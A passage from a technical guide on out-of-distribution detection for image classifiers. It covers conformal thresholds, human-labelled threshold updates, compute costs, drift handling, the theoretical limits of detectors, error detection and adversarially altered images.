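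3. Find the largest k for which the k-th lowest p-value is at most α × k / m.
4. Flag the k inputs with the lowest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

The procedure can fail when p-values depend on each other, as conformal p-values do because they all use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works under this kind of dependence, again on average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the actual share of wrong flags in a given batch, which can be well above the average.

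The procedure needs a large calibration set when OOD inputs are rare. With 999 calibration examples, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. If a day has 10,000 inputs and α is 20%, α × k / m reaches 0.001 only at k = 50. The procedure therefore flags either at least 50 inputs or none, so if only 30 inputs stand out, it flags none of them. With 9,999 calibration examples, the smallest number it can flag, other than zero, falls to five.

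### False alarms in each class

An overall false alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between classes. If 90% of ID inputs belong to common classes with a false alarm rate of 3%, and 10% belong to rare classes with a rate of 23%, the overall rate is still 5%. Inputs from the rare classes go to review almost eight times as often. In a medical system, that could mean delays for patients with uncommon conditions.

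The deployer should therefore measure the false alarm rate separately for each class in held-out data. One remedy for uneven rates is to compare each new input only with calibration examples that received the same predicted class, since its true class is unknown. The ranking argument still applies within each group, so the guarantee holds for each predicted class. It doesn't hold for each true class, because a rare animal that the classifier mistakes for a dog is compared with calibration examples that were also predicted to be dogs.

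Setting a separate threshold for each class leaves fewer calibration examples per threshold, and a class with 100 examples has the wide range shown in the top row of the table above. Merging similar rare classes into one group is a reasonable compromise. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops localised p-values, a finer alternative for detecting inputs that are unusual given their circumstances even if they are not unusual overall.

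### Adjusting the threshold with labels from people

If people review the flagged inputs anyway, their decisions can help to set the threshold. Vishwakarma and colleagues designed a system that keeps the miss rate, instead of the false alarm rate, below a chosen limit such as 5%. (Their paper calls a missed OOD input a false positive, while Bates and colleagues use that term for a flagged ID input.) It works as follows:

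1. At first, an expert labels every input as ID or OOD.
2. The system uses the labelled OOD inputs to estimate the miss rate at each possible threshold, and adds a margin for uncertainty.
3. It picks the most lenient threshold at which the estimate plus the margin stays within the limit.
4. From then on, the expert labels every flagged input and a random 20% of the accepted ones, and the system keeps updating the threshold.

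The random sample of accepted inputs is necessary because the detector's misses are all among the inputs it accepted. The expert checks one in five accepted inputs, so each OOD input found in the sample represents an estimated five misses. If the expert finds 180 OOD inputs among the flagged inputs and 4 in the sample, the estimated number of misses is 20 and the estimated miss rate is 20 / (180 + 20), or 10%.

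The initial phase can be long. The table shows how many inputs the expert had to label in a simulation before the system found a safe threshold for a 5% limit.

| OOD share | Inputs labelled | OOD inputs among them, about |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

The system needed about 354 OOD inputs regardless of how common they were. If 1% of inputs were OOD, finding that many would mean labelling about 35,000 inputs, or three and a half days of the stream in the example above. If the detector accepts 9,435 inputs a day, labelling a random 20% of them would take 1,887 labels, compared with 565 for the flagged inputs. A smaller sample would reduce the work but widen the margin.

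The miss rate at a given threshold depends only on the OOD inputs. It stays the same if OOD inputs become more common or the ID data change, but it can change if a new kind of OOD input appears. The system can adapt by estimating the miss rate from only the most recent OOD inputs. Using fewer inputs lets it react sooner but widens the margin around the estimate. The system can also restart when the estimate minus the margin exceeds the limit, sending every input to the expert until it finds a new safe threshold.

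If the score separates ID from OOD inputs badly, a safe threshold sends most ID inputs to the expert too. Yamada and colleagues' system, ASAT, therefore updates the score as well as the threshold. It trains a small network on the classifier's embeddings to separate the stored ID data from the OOD inputs that people have found. On CIFAR-10, starting from the energy score, ASAT eventually raised the share of accepted ID inputs by more than 40% compared with adjusting the threshold alone, while misses stayed below 5%.

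ASAT can exceed the 5% limit when the OOD inputs change. In a test where they switched from photographs of places to CIFAR-100, it exceeded the limit by more than the simpler system did because its new score had specialised in the old inputs, although it recovered quickly. The formal guarantee covers a more cautious version than the one in the experiments, and Yamada and colleagues assume that the experts make no mistakes. OOD inputs made up 20% of the stream in the main tests. For a deployment with 1% OOD inputs, adjusting the threshold alone looks like a more realistic starting point.

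### Memory and speed

Scores computed from probabilities or logits require almost no computation beyond running the classifier. KNN distance also requires storing the training embeddings, which take about 10.5 GB for ImageNet and a ResNet-50 (1.28 million embeddings × 2,048 numbers × 4 bytes). Storing each number in two bytes instead of four halves this. Keeping only a random 1% of the embeddings, which worked about as well in the tests described earlier, reduces it to 105 MB even at four bytes per number.

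Sun and colleagues measured the time per image on ImageNet, including the time to run the network.

| Score | Time per image |
|---|---|
| MSP or energy | 7.04 ms |
| KNN distance, 1% of embeddings | 7.04 ms |
| KNN distance, all embeddings | 10.31 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 35.83 ms |

Even an exact search through all the embeddings added only 3.3 milliseconds per input, or 33 seconds for 10,000 inputs. Mahalanobis distance was the slowest, although it needs far fewer multiplications than the exact search, so its slowness is probably due more to its code than to the method. Absolute times will differ on other hardware.

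With many millions of embeddings or a tight time limit, approximate search can speed up the detector. A common version groups the stored embeddings into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters nearest to the new input. If ImageNet's embeddings are split into 1,000 equal clusters, searching the nearest ten takes about 13,800 comparisons (1,000 with cluster centres and 12,800 with embeddings) instead of 1.28 million. Approximate search saves memory only if the index also compresses the embeddings.

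An approximate nearest-neighbour index can miss a true neighbour and return a more distant one, which raises the KNN distance. The deployer should therefore compute the calibration scores with the same index and settings as in production. If the stored set is subsampled, calibration should use the same subsample, because distances to the tenth-nearest neighbour are larger when the stored set is smaller. For a dataset the size of ImageNet, subsampling is simpler than using an approximate index and seems to be enough.

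### What to do with flagged inputs

Published accounts of these detectors in production are hard to find. The arc-welding study and DataEval's library are close to industrial use, but neither documents how a running system handled the inputs it flagged. The advice here is therefore based on the arithmetic above and on research systems.

In the systems of Vishwakarma et al. and Yamada et al., an expert's answer replaces the classifier's. Other applications may allow a response that takes less work, such as asking the user for a clearer photograph or falling back on a cautious default. If nobody can review the flags, the system can at least withhold the label or mark it as doubtful.

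Reviewers should record whether each flagged input was OOD, ID and correctly classified, or ID and misclassified. A detector that flags many ID inputs may still be worth running if the classifier got a large share of them wrong. Storing each score with the model and threshold versions also lets the team work out later which inputs a different threshold would have flagged.

Reviewers can't learn about misses from flagged inputs, and they learn little from a small random sample of accepted ones. In the daily example, 30 of the 9,435 accepted inputs are OOD, so a random sample of 200 would contain fewer than one on average. Reviewers can find more by sampling inputs close to the threshold at a higher rate. They can then estimate the number of misses by weighting each sampled input by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Vishwakarma and colleagues do with their sample.

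Scores added to the calibration set should come from a random sample of all ID inputs, because adding only the false alarms makes the detector flag too few inputs. Suppose a team adds one day's 495 false alarms to 1,000 calibration scores and again sets the threshold to flag 5% of the set. About 545 of the scores are beyond the old threshold, but only the most extreme 75 would be beyond the new one. The true false alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 0.7%, and the detector would miss many more OOD inputs.

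### When the ID data drift

New cameras, seasons and users can change the ID data without adding any new classes. If the change makes ID inputs look less typical, the false-alarm rate rises at the same threshold. In the example, a rise in that rate from 5% to 10% would add 495 reviews a day.

The daily number of flags is an easy warning sign. With a true false alarm rate of 5% and no OOD inputs, 10,000 independent inputs a day produce about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of about 22. But a threshold based on 1,000 calibration examples may have a true rate of 4.3% or 5.7%, which changes the daily count by about 70 flags, as much as 1% OOD inputs would. The count from the system's first few weeks is therefore a better baseline than the nominal 5%.

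Fisher's method combines many p-values into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues show that it gives too many false alarms with conformal p-values, because an unlucky calibration set shifts all of them together. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. Bates and colleagues also derive a correction.

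The team can't tell from a rise in flags alone what caused it. Balachandran proves that unlabelled data can look exactly the same whether the ID inputs have become more varied or OOD inputs resembling the rarer ID ones have arrived. Having people label a modest random sample of recent flags can usually show which has happened. If the flagged inputs belong to known classes and the classifier still labels them correctly, the team should collect a new calibration set. If accuracy has also dropped, the team should address the classifier before adjusting the threshold.

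A team without labels can still limit false alarms by choosing a cautious threshold. Balachandran sets the threshold on the unlabelled stream. If the target false alarm rate is 10% and at most 5% of the stream is OOD, the detector flags the most extreme 9.5% of inputs. Even if every flagged input were ID, the false alarm rate would not exceed 10%. With a further margin for sampling error, the rate averaged 4.2% across 1,695 tests with drift. However, the detector typically caught only about two thirds as many OOD inputs as one with an ideal threshold.

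### Updating the stored data

Some detectors add live inputs to their stored data without human labels, to keep up with drift. Balachandran found this risky when OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts. In detectors that stored supposed OOD examples, more than 90% of the stored examples were actually ID, and AUROC fell by 16 points on average. Once ID inputs are stored as OOD, the detector rates similar inputs as more likely to be OOD and adds those too. Detectors that added supposed ID inputs to the training embeddings lost 2.6 points. There was little to gain, since adding thousands of real ID examples changed AUROC by less than half a point. A person should therefore check inputs before they are added to the stored data.

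Changing the classifier makes the old stored data obsolete, because retraining moves the embeddings, and the distance between a new network's embedding and an old network's has no useful meaning. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, study classifiers that learn new classes over time. They note that such training can substantially alter the embeddings a detector relies on, and that methods based on class averages often recompute those averages from saved examples after each training stage.

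After any update to the weights, a team should:

1. Run the stored training examples through the new network. At 7 milliseconds per image, all of ImageNet takes about two and a half hours and a 1% sample about 90 seconds.
2. Add examples of any new classes to both the stored set and the calibration set. Otherwise the detector may keep flagging inputs that the classifier now recognises.
3. Recompute everything derived from the old outputs, including class averages, covariance matrices, class confidence averages and Cleanlab's scaling factor.
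4. Score the calibration set again and set a new threshold. If the classifier trained on any of those examples, replace them first.
5. Compare the old and new detectors on a fixed collection of known OOD inputs, leaving out any whose class the classifier has since learned.

The team has to keep the original inputs for this, because it can't compute new embeddings from old ones. It should also release the classifier, stored data and threshold together, so that a new network never runs with an old threshold. The team should repeat the same steps after changing image resizing or text processing, since these changes can shift the embeddings even when the weights stay the same.

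## Which inputs are missed or wrongly flagged

A detector with a carefully set threshold can still miss many OOD inputs, because its score measures something other than whether an input comes from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this applies to every detector built on an ordinary classifier. Scores computed from embeddings measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and scores computed from predictions measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. The researchers see no simple fix. They give their full evidence in an extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

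### OOD inputs with ordinary embeddings

A classifier only needs to learn features that help separate its known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Separating cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The network was 95% accurate on its three classes, but Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

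They estimated how much this kind of overlap matters on ImageNet, using two ResNets, two vision transformers and three OOD datasets (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist). For each pair of model and dataset, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings labelled ID or OOD and tested it on held-out examples. They call it an oracle because it learns from OOD labels, which a real detector doesn't have. They treat its AUROC as the highest that any embedding-based score could reach, and the shortfall from 100% as irreducible error. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder datasets from ImageNet.

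Mahalanobis distance fell well short of the oracle, largely because it also counts directions in which ID and OOD embeddings hardly differ. To measure this, the researchers found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD embeddings and kept only the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, and on the transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

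Choosing directions this way requires OOD examples, and the choice doesn't carry over to other OOD data. On one transformer, keeping the 32 directions that suited ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to reduce the effect of unhelpful directions using only ID data, but on the transformers they performed only slightly better than plain Mahalanobis distance, or worse.

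### Uncertain familiar inputs and confident unfamiliar ones

Kirsch and colleagues objected that scores computed from predictions can wrongly flag familiar but ambiguous inputs and miss unfamiliar ones that the classifier labels confidently. Both errors occur on ImageNet.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. More than one label is then correct, so the classifier should be uncertain even though the image comes from the same distribution as the training data. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these images and tested how well prediction scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images. The AUROC was only about 60%.

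Prediction scores often missed striped surfaces from Textures. The classifiers were about as confident on these images as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so every score did little better than chance at telling them apart. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was above 60% for each of MSP, maximum logit, entropy and energy. For MSP it was 66.5%, meaning that on average about two thirds of the OOD images were accepted as in-distribution.

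Their results on text are harder to interpret. They took a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. FPR95 was 95% to 96%, no better than a random score, which would accept 95% of the pairs. But SNLI has the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and accepting the pairs may be right if the model labels them correctly. On QNLI, which comes from a question-answering task, FPR95 was 83% to 88% in the results table but above 92% in the main text.

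### Combined scores and larger models

Combining the two kinds of score does not reliably help. Li and colleagues put Mahalanobis distance and MSP on the same scale and added them. The sum helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, another combined score, was also inconsistent. Combining scores helps only when they fail on different inputs. If a dog has the embedding of a typical cat, both kinds of score miss it, because the network computes the logits from the embedding and they are also those of a typical cat.

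Larger models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best of six detectors did worse than the oracle. But the maximum logit's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was much lower with this transformer than with a ResNet-50, at 45% compared with 80%. That difference would matter to someone deploying the classifier, whether or not the score measures the right thing.

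Some of the gains from pretraining arise because the pretraining data included the supposedly new classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD than expected from their accuracy, but ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K.

Outlier exposure, which retrains the classifier with OOD examples, improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on known classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. The researchers also trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class of "other" objects, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

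### How far the argument reaches

An irreducible error is specific to one classifier and one kind of OOD input. The network that confuses dogs with cats may still detect handwritten digits easily, and several detectors in the earlier benchmarks separated such far-OOD inputs almost perfectly. If 90% of the OOD inputs are of a kind detected with an AUROC of 99%, and the other 10% are like the dogs and detected with an AUROC of 54%, the overall AUROC is 94.5%. The detector is useful, but the overall AUROC doesn't show that it can barely detect the second kind, which is a reason to test each kind separately.

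A detector that measures the wrong quantity can still rank inputs well. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID inputs are numbers drawn from a Gaussian centred on 0 and OOD inputs from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 85.5%, while ranking them by the number itself gives 92.1%, so even a perfect model of the ID data isn't the best detector here. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, distance would still give 85.5%, but the number itself would give only 7.9%. Someone who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive therefore has good reason to prefer distance.

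The oracle's AUROC is also an uncertain upper limit on a real detector's AUROC. The oracle is linear and uses only the last layer's embedding, so a detector with a curved boundary or access to an earlier layer might separate inputs that the oracle cannot. The oracle's AUROC can also be higher than any real detector could reach, because the oracle may learn to recognise a particular dataset, perhaps by its photographic style, instead of what makes an input unfamiliar.

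Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this second effect. They trained a similar linear classifier on ID and OOD embeddings and tested it on unused images from the same OOD dataset and, separately, on a dataset left out of training. They compared it with a variant of Mahalanobis distance that uses no OOD data. The table gives the average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures.

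| OOD data used to fit the score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| The same dataset as in the test | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Other datasets | 91.7% | 74.7% |

The oracle loses most of its advantage when the OOD inputs come from a new source. On CIFAR-100, training on other OOD datasets was worse than using no OOD data. The gap between a detector and an oracle therefore measures how much information the embeddings contain about one dataset, not how much a better detector could gain in deployment. Using OOD data sparingly seems safe, since choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not inflate the results.

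*Decodable but Not Detectable* responds to the position paper and supports part of it. In 19 tests, a linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it. The paper also describes a failure caused by a mistake in the test. A benchmark of scanned documents used memos as the OOD class, even though the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, and KNN distance had 63.4%. After memos were removed and the network was retrained, they reached 91.1% and 92.4%.

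Other failures are widespread and harder to correct. In *MOOD*, the benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, every unsupervised detector's median AUROC across 264 settings was within one point of chance. A detector that works on photographs may therefore be nearly useless in another field.

### When ID data are enough to learn a detector

Learning theory offers a more general account of when detection can succeed. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given only ID examples, can get as close as desired to the best available detector with enough examples. The same algorithm must work for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

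They prove that this is generally impossible if the two distributions can overlap. Suppose 10% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs are blurred photographs that look alike. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs if the detector flags or accepts all the blurred photographs.

| OOD share | False alarms if it flags them | Misses if it accepts them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 50 |
| 50% | 500 | 2,500 |

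If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the detector should accept the blurred photographs in the first case and flag them in the second. The ID training data don't show which case applies.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for this metric. The best ranking can still depend on where the OOD inputs lie, as in the example with Gaussians centred on 2 and −2.

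Detection can be impossible even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. Suppose that ID inputs can be any number between 0 and 1 except a single unknown number, and that every OOD input is that number. No finite set of ID examples is enough to identify the missing number. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses sets of this form to disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper, which proposed a simple condition for learnability when a perfect detector exists.

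They also prove that detection can succeed if every OOD input is more than a known distance from all possible ID inputs. An algorithm can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest, which is essentially KNN distance with K = 1. With enough examples, it accepts nearly all ID inputs and no OOD ones. If the ID inputs also lie in a region of limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution that meets these conditions. Otherwise, the number needed depends on the distribution.

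Near-OOD detection is also learnable under some conditions, for example if the two distributions don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work better in practice than the earlier theory implied because real data have properties like these.

These guarantees require very many examples when embeddings have many dimensions. Dividing each of 100 dimensions in half gives about 10³⁰ regions to cover, so KNN distance can work well only if real embeddings occupy a tiny part of that space. In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs must also be separated in the embeddings or probabilities the detector uses. In the three-class network, the embeddings of cats and dogs overlap even though their photographs are easy to tell apart, and more photographs of cats, airplanes and trucks would not necessarily separate them.

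The theory shows that no detector can work for every possible kind of OOD input, and Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms. The theory doesn't predict how well a given detector will do on a given dataset.

### Flagging the classifier's errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should flag inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not those inputs are OOD. They call such inputs out of model scope. Under this definition, the monitor should accept an unusually bright photograph of a cat if the classifier still recognises the cat, and flag an ordinary photograph that the classifier mislabels.

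They tested how far the two goals differ, using classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. They paired each training set with nine OOD datasets: three with new classes, three with changed brightness, blur or resolution, and three with deliberately altered images. With two network architectures, this made 54 tests.

A simulated perfect detector, which used the true in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) labels, still missed some of the classifier's errors because the classifier also mislabels some ID images. With new classes as the OOD data, it missed more than 7% of the errors in the median test, and it missed more with the other two kinds of OOD data. It also flagged many correct predictions. When CIFAR-10 images were brightened by a factor of three, the classifier still labelled 55% of them correctly, so a detector that flagged all the brightened images would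 reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

The share of errors that an OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a classifier is 94% accurate on ID inputs, and every OOD input belongs to a new class. With 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD inputs, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the detector catches 100 of 694 errors, or 14%. The objection is therefore stronger in a typical deployment, where OOD inputs are rarer, than the experiments suggest.

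Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The monitors' relative performance differed between detecting OOD inputs and detecting the classifier's errors, so a comparison on OOD data doesn't reliably show which monitor is best for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, adopts error detection as its goal for similar reasons.

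If a monitor is meant to catch errors, one study recommends building its reference data only from training examples that the classifier gets right. The study tested this on a monitor that draws boxes around the training embeddings and flags whatever falls outside. The share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with little change in the share of flags that were right. The study did not test this with KNN or Mahalanobis distance. The effect on those scores may be small, because one of the study's networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

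Error detection requires a correct label for every input, and that label, like OOD status, can be unclear. Guérin and colleagues call error detection unambiguous, but they also ask whether a badly overexposed photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The answer determines both whether the image is OOD and whether the classifier made an error.

Keeping OOD detection as a separate goal is also useful in practice. A reviewer can correct a misclassified animal by choosing another known class, but a truck may require a new class or a different system. The classifier may also get an unfamiliar input right by luck.

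Detecting OOD inputs and detecting errors are the same goal for inputs from new classes, because the classifier cannot be right about them. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD examples in tests of error detection, which rarely contain them. A deployer who cares about both goals should report how many ID errors and how many OOD inputs the monitor catches at the same threshold. Doing both well may require two scores, given how differently MSP and GRAM treated misclassified inputs in tests by Krumpl and colleagues.

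### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone can change an image so slightly that it looks ordinary to a person but the classifier mislabels it. The changed image still belongs to a known class, and the property a detector measures may stay within its normal range. Detectors designed for accidental changes therefore provide little protection against such images.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested 15 existing detectors on ImageNet images altered in ten ways designed to fool the classifier, not the detectors. The table gives the average AUROC of some of these detectors and of the paper's own method on four networks.

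| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.6% | 61.4% | 58.4% | 60.0% |
| Energy | 54.6% | 70.3% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| GEN | 55.5% | 70.2% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
| KNN distance | 58.0% | 58.9% | 55.0% | 59.2% |
| ViM | 56.6% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| TriScore | 62.1% | 72.0% | 63.1% | 65.9% |

KNN distance and ViM scored 26 to 28 points lower on altered inputs than they averaged on ordinary OOD images. Good results on a standard benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a method will detect altered inputs.

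TriScore combines three measurements. The first is the energy, computed after subtracting each class's average logit. The second estimates the smallest change to the network's features that would switch the prediction to a different class. The third is how much the probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. For each image, TriScore gives more weight to the measurements most unusual compared with ID data.

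TriScore had the best average AUROC on all four networks, but to catch 95% of the altered images, it would have to flag 71% to 89% of ordinary ones. Seven existing detectors did better on average on ordinary OOD images. TriScore also needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes per image.

Gursoy and Mansard report that TriScore is not robust to images altered to evade it. Many of these images also evaded MSP, energy and GEN. A team that expects deliberate manipulation should treat it as a separate security problem and not rely on an OOD detector as its main defence.

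### Finding the cause of a failure

When a detector fails on a known kind of OOD input, a linear classifier like the oracle above can help find out why. The team trains it to separate the embeddings of ID and OOD examples, then measures its AUROC on held-out examples. Held-out examples are essential because, with 2,048 numbers per embedding and only 500 examples, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any two groups it trains on.

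If the linear classifier also does badly, the embeddings probably lack the information needed to separate OOD inputs, and another score computed from them is unlikely to help much. If it does well, the embeddings contain that information but the score captures it poorly. When the linear classifier's AUROC is close to 100% and every detector's is below 65%, the supposed OOD class may instead have been in the training data. In controlled tests, *Decodable but Not Detectable* found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks this way, with one false alarm in 32 clean settings. The same pattern appeared for CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, which is a hard test but not a leak, so a team should search the training data to confirm the cause.

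The table lists common symptoms, starting with those that point to mistakes in the set-up.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC far below 50% | Reversed score, or a known class used as OOD | Check the sign on obvious OOD inputs; search the training and stored data for the OOD class |
| More false alarms than planned from the first day | Threshold set on training data, or different code in production | Score held-out ID examples with the production system |
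| Detection worsens after retraining | Old stored embeddings, or a training recipe that doesn't suit the score | Recompute the stored data and threshold, then compare several scores again |
| Good test results but many misses in use | Settings fitted to one OOD dataset, or a difference in file format | Leave a whole OOD dataset out of tuning; process ID and OOD files identically |
| KNN distance misses one kind of OOD input | Examples of it in the stored set, or overlapping embeddings | Look at the nearest stored examples, then train the linear classifier |
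| All scores are near chance on one kind of OOD input | The network never learned the relevant features | Train the linear classifier; try embeddings from a broadly pretrained model |
| Many flagged inputs fit two known classes | The score measures uncertainty about the label | Compare the flags with those from KNN distance |
| One known class produces most of the false alarms | Few or varied training examples, or low confidence | Measure the false alarm rate and typical score for each class |
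| False alarms rise after a change of camera or season | Covariate shift | Label a random sample of recent flags and measure accuracy on it |
| Most flags are wrong although the false alarm rate is on target | OOD inputs are rare | Calculate the expected share of correct flags |
| The classifier's mistakes on known classes pass | The score responds to unfamiliar inputs, not to errors | Measure error detection separately; add MSP or entropy |
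| Slightly altered images pass with wrong labels | Deliberate manipulation | Test altered images separately and involve the security team |
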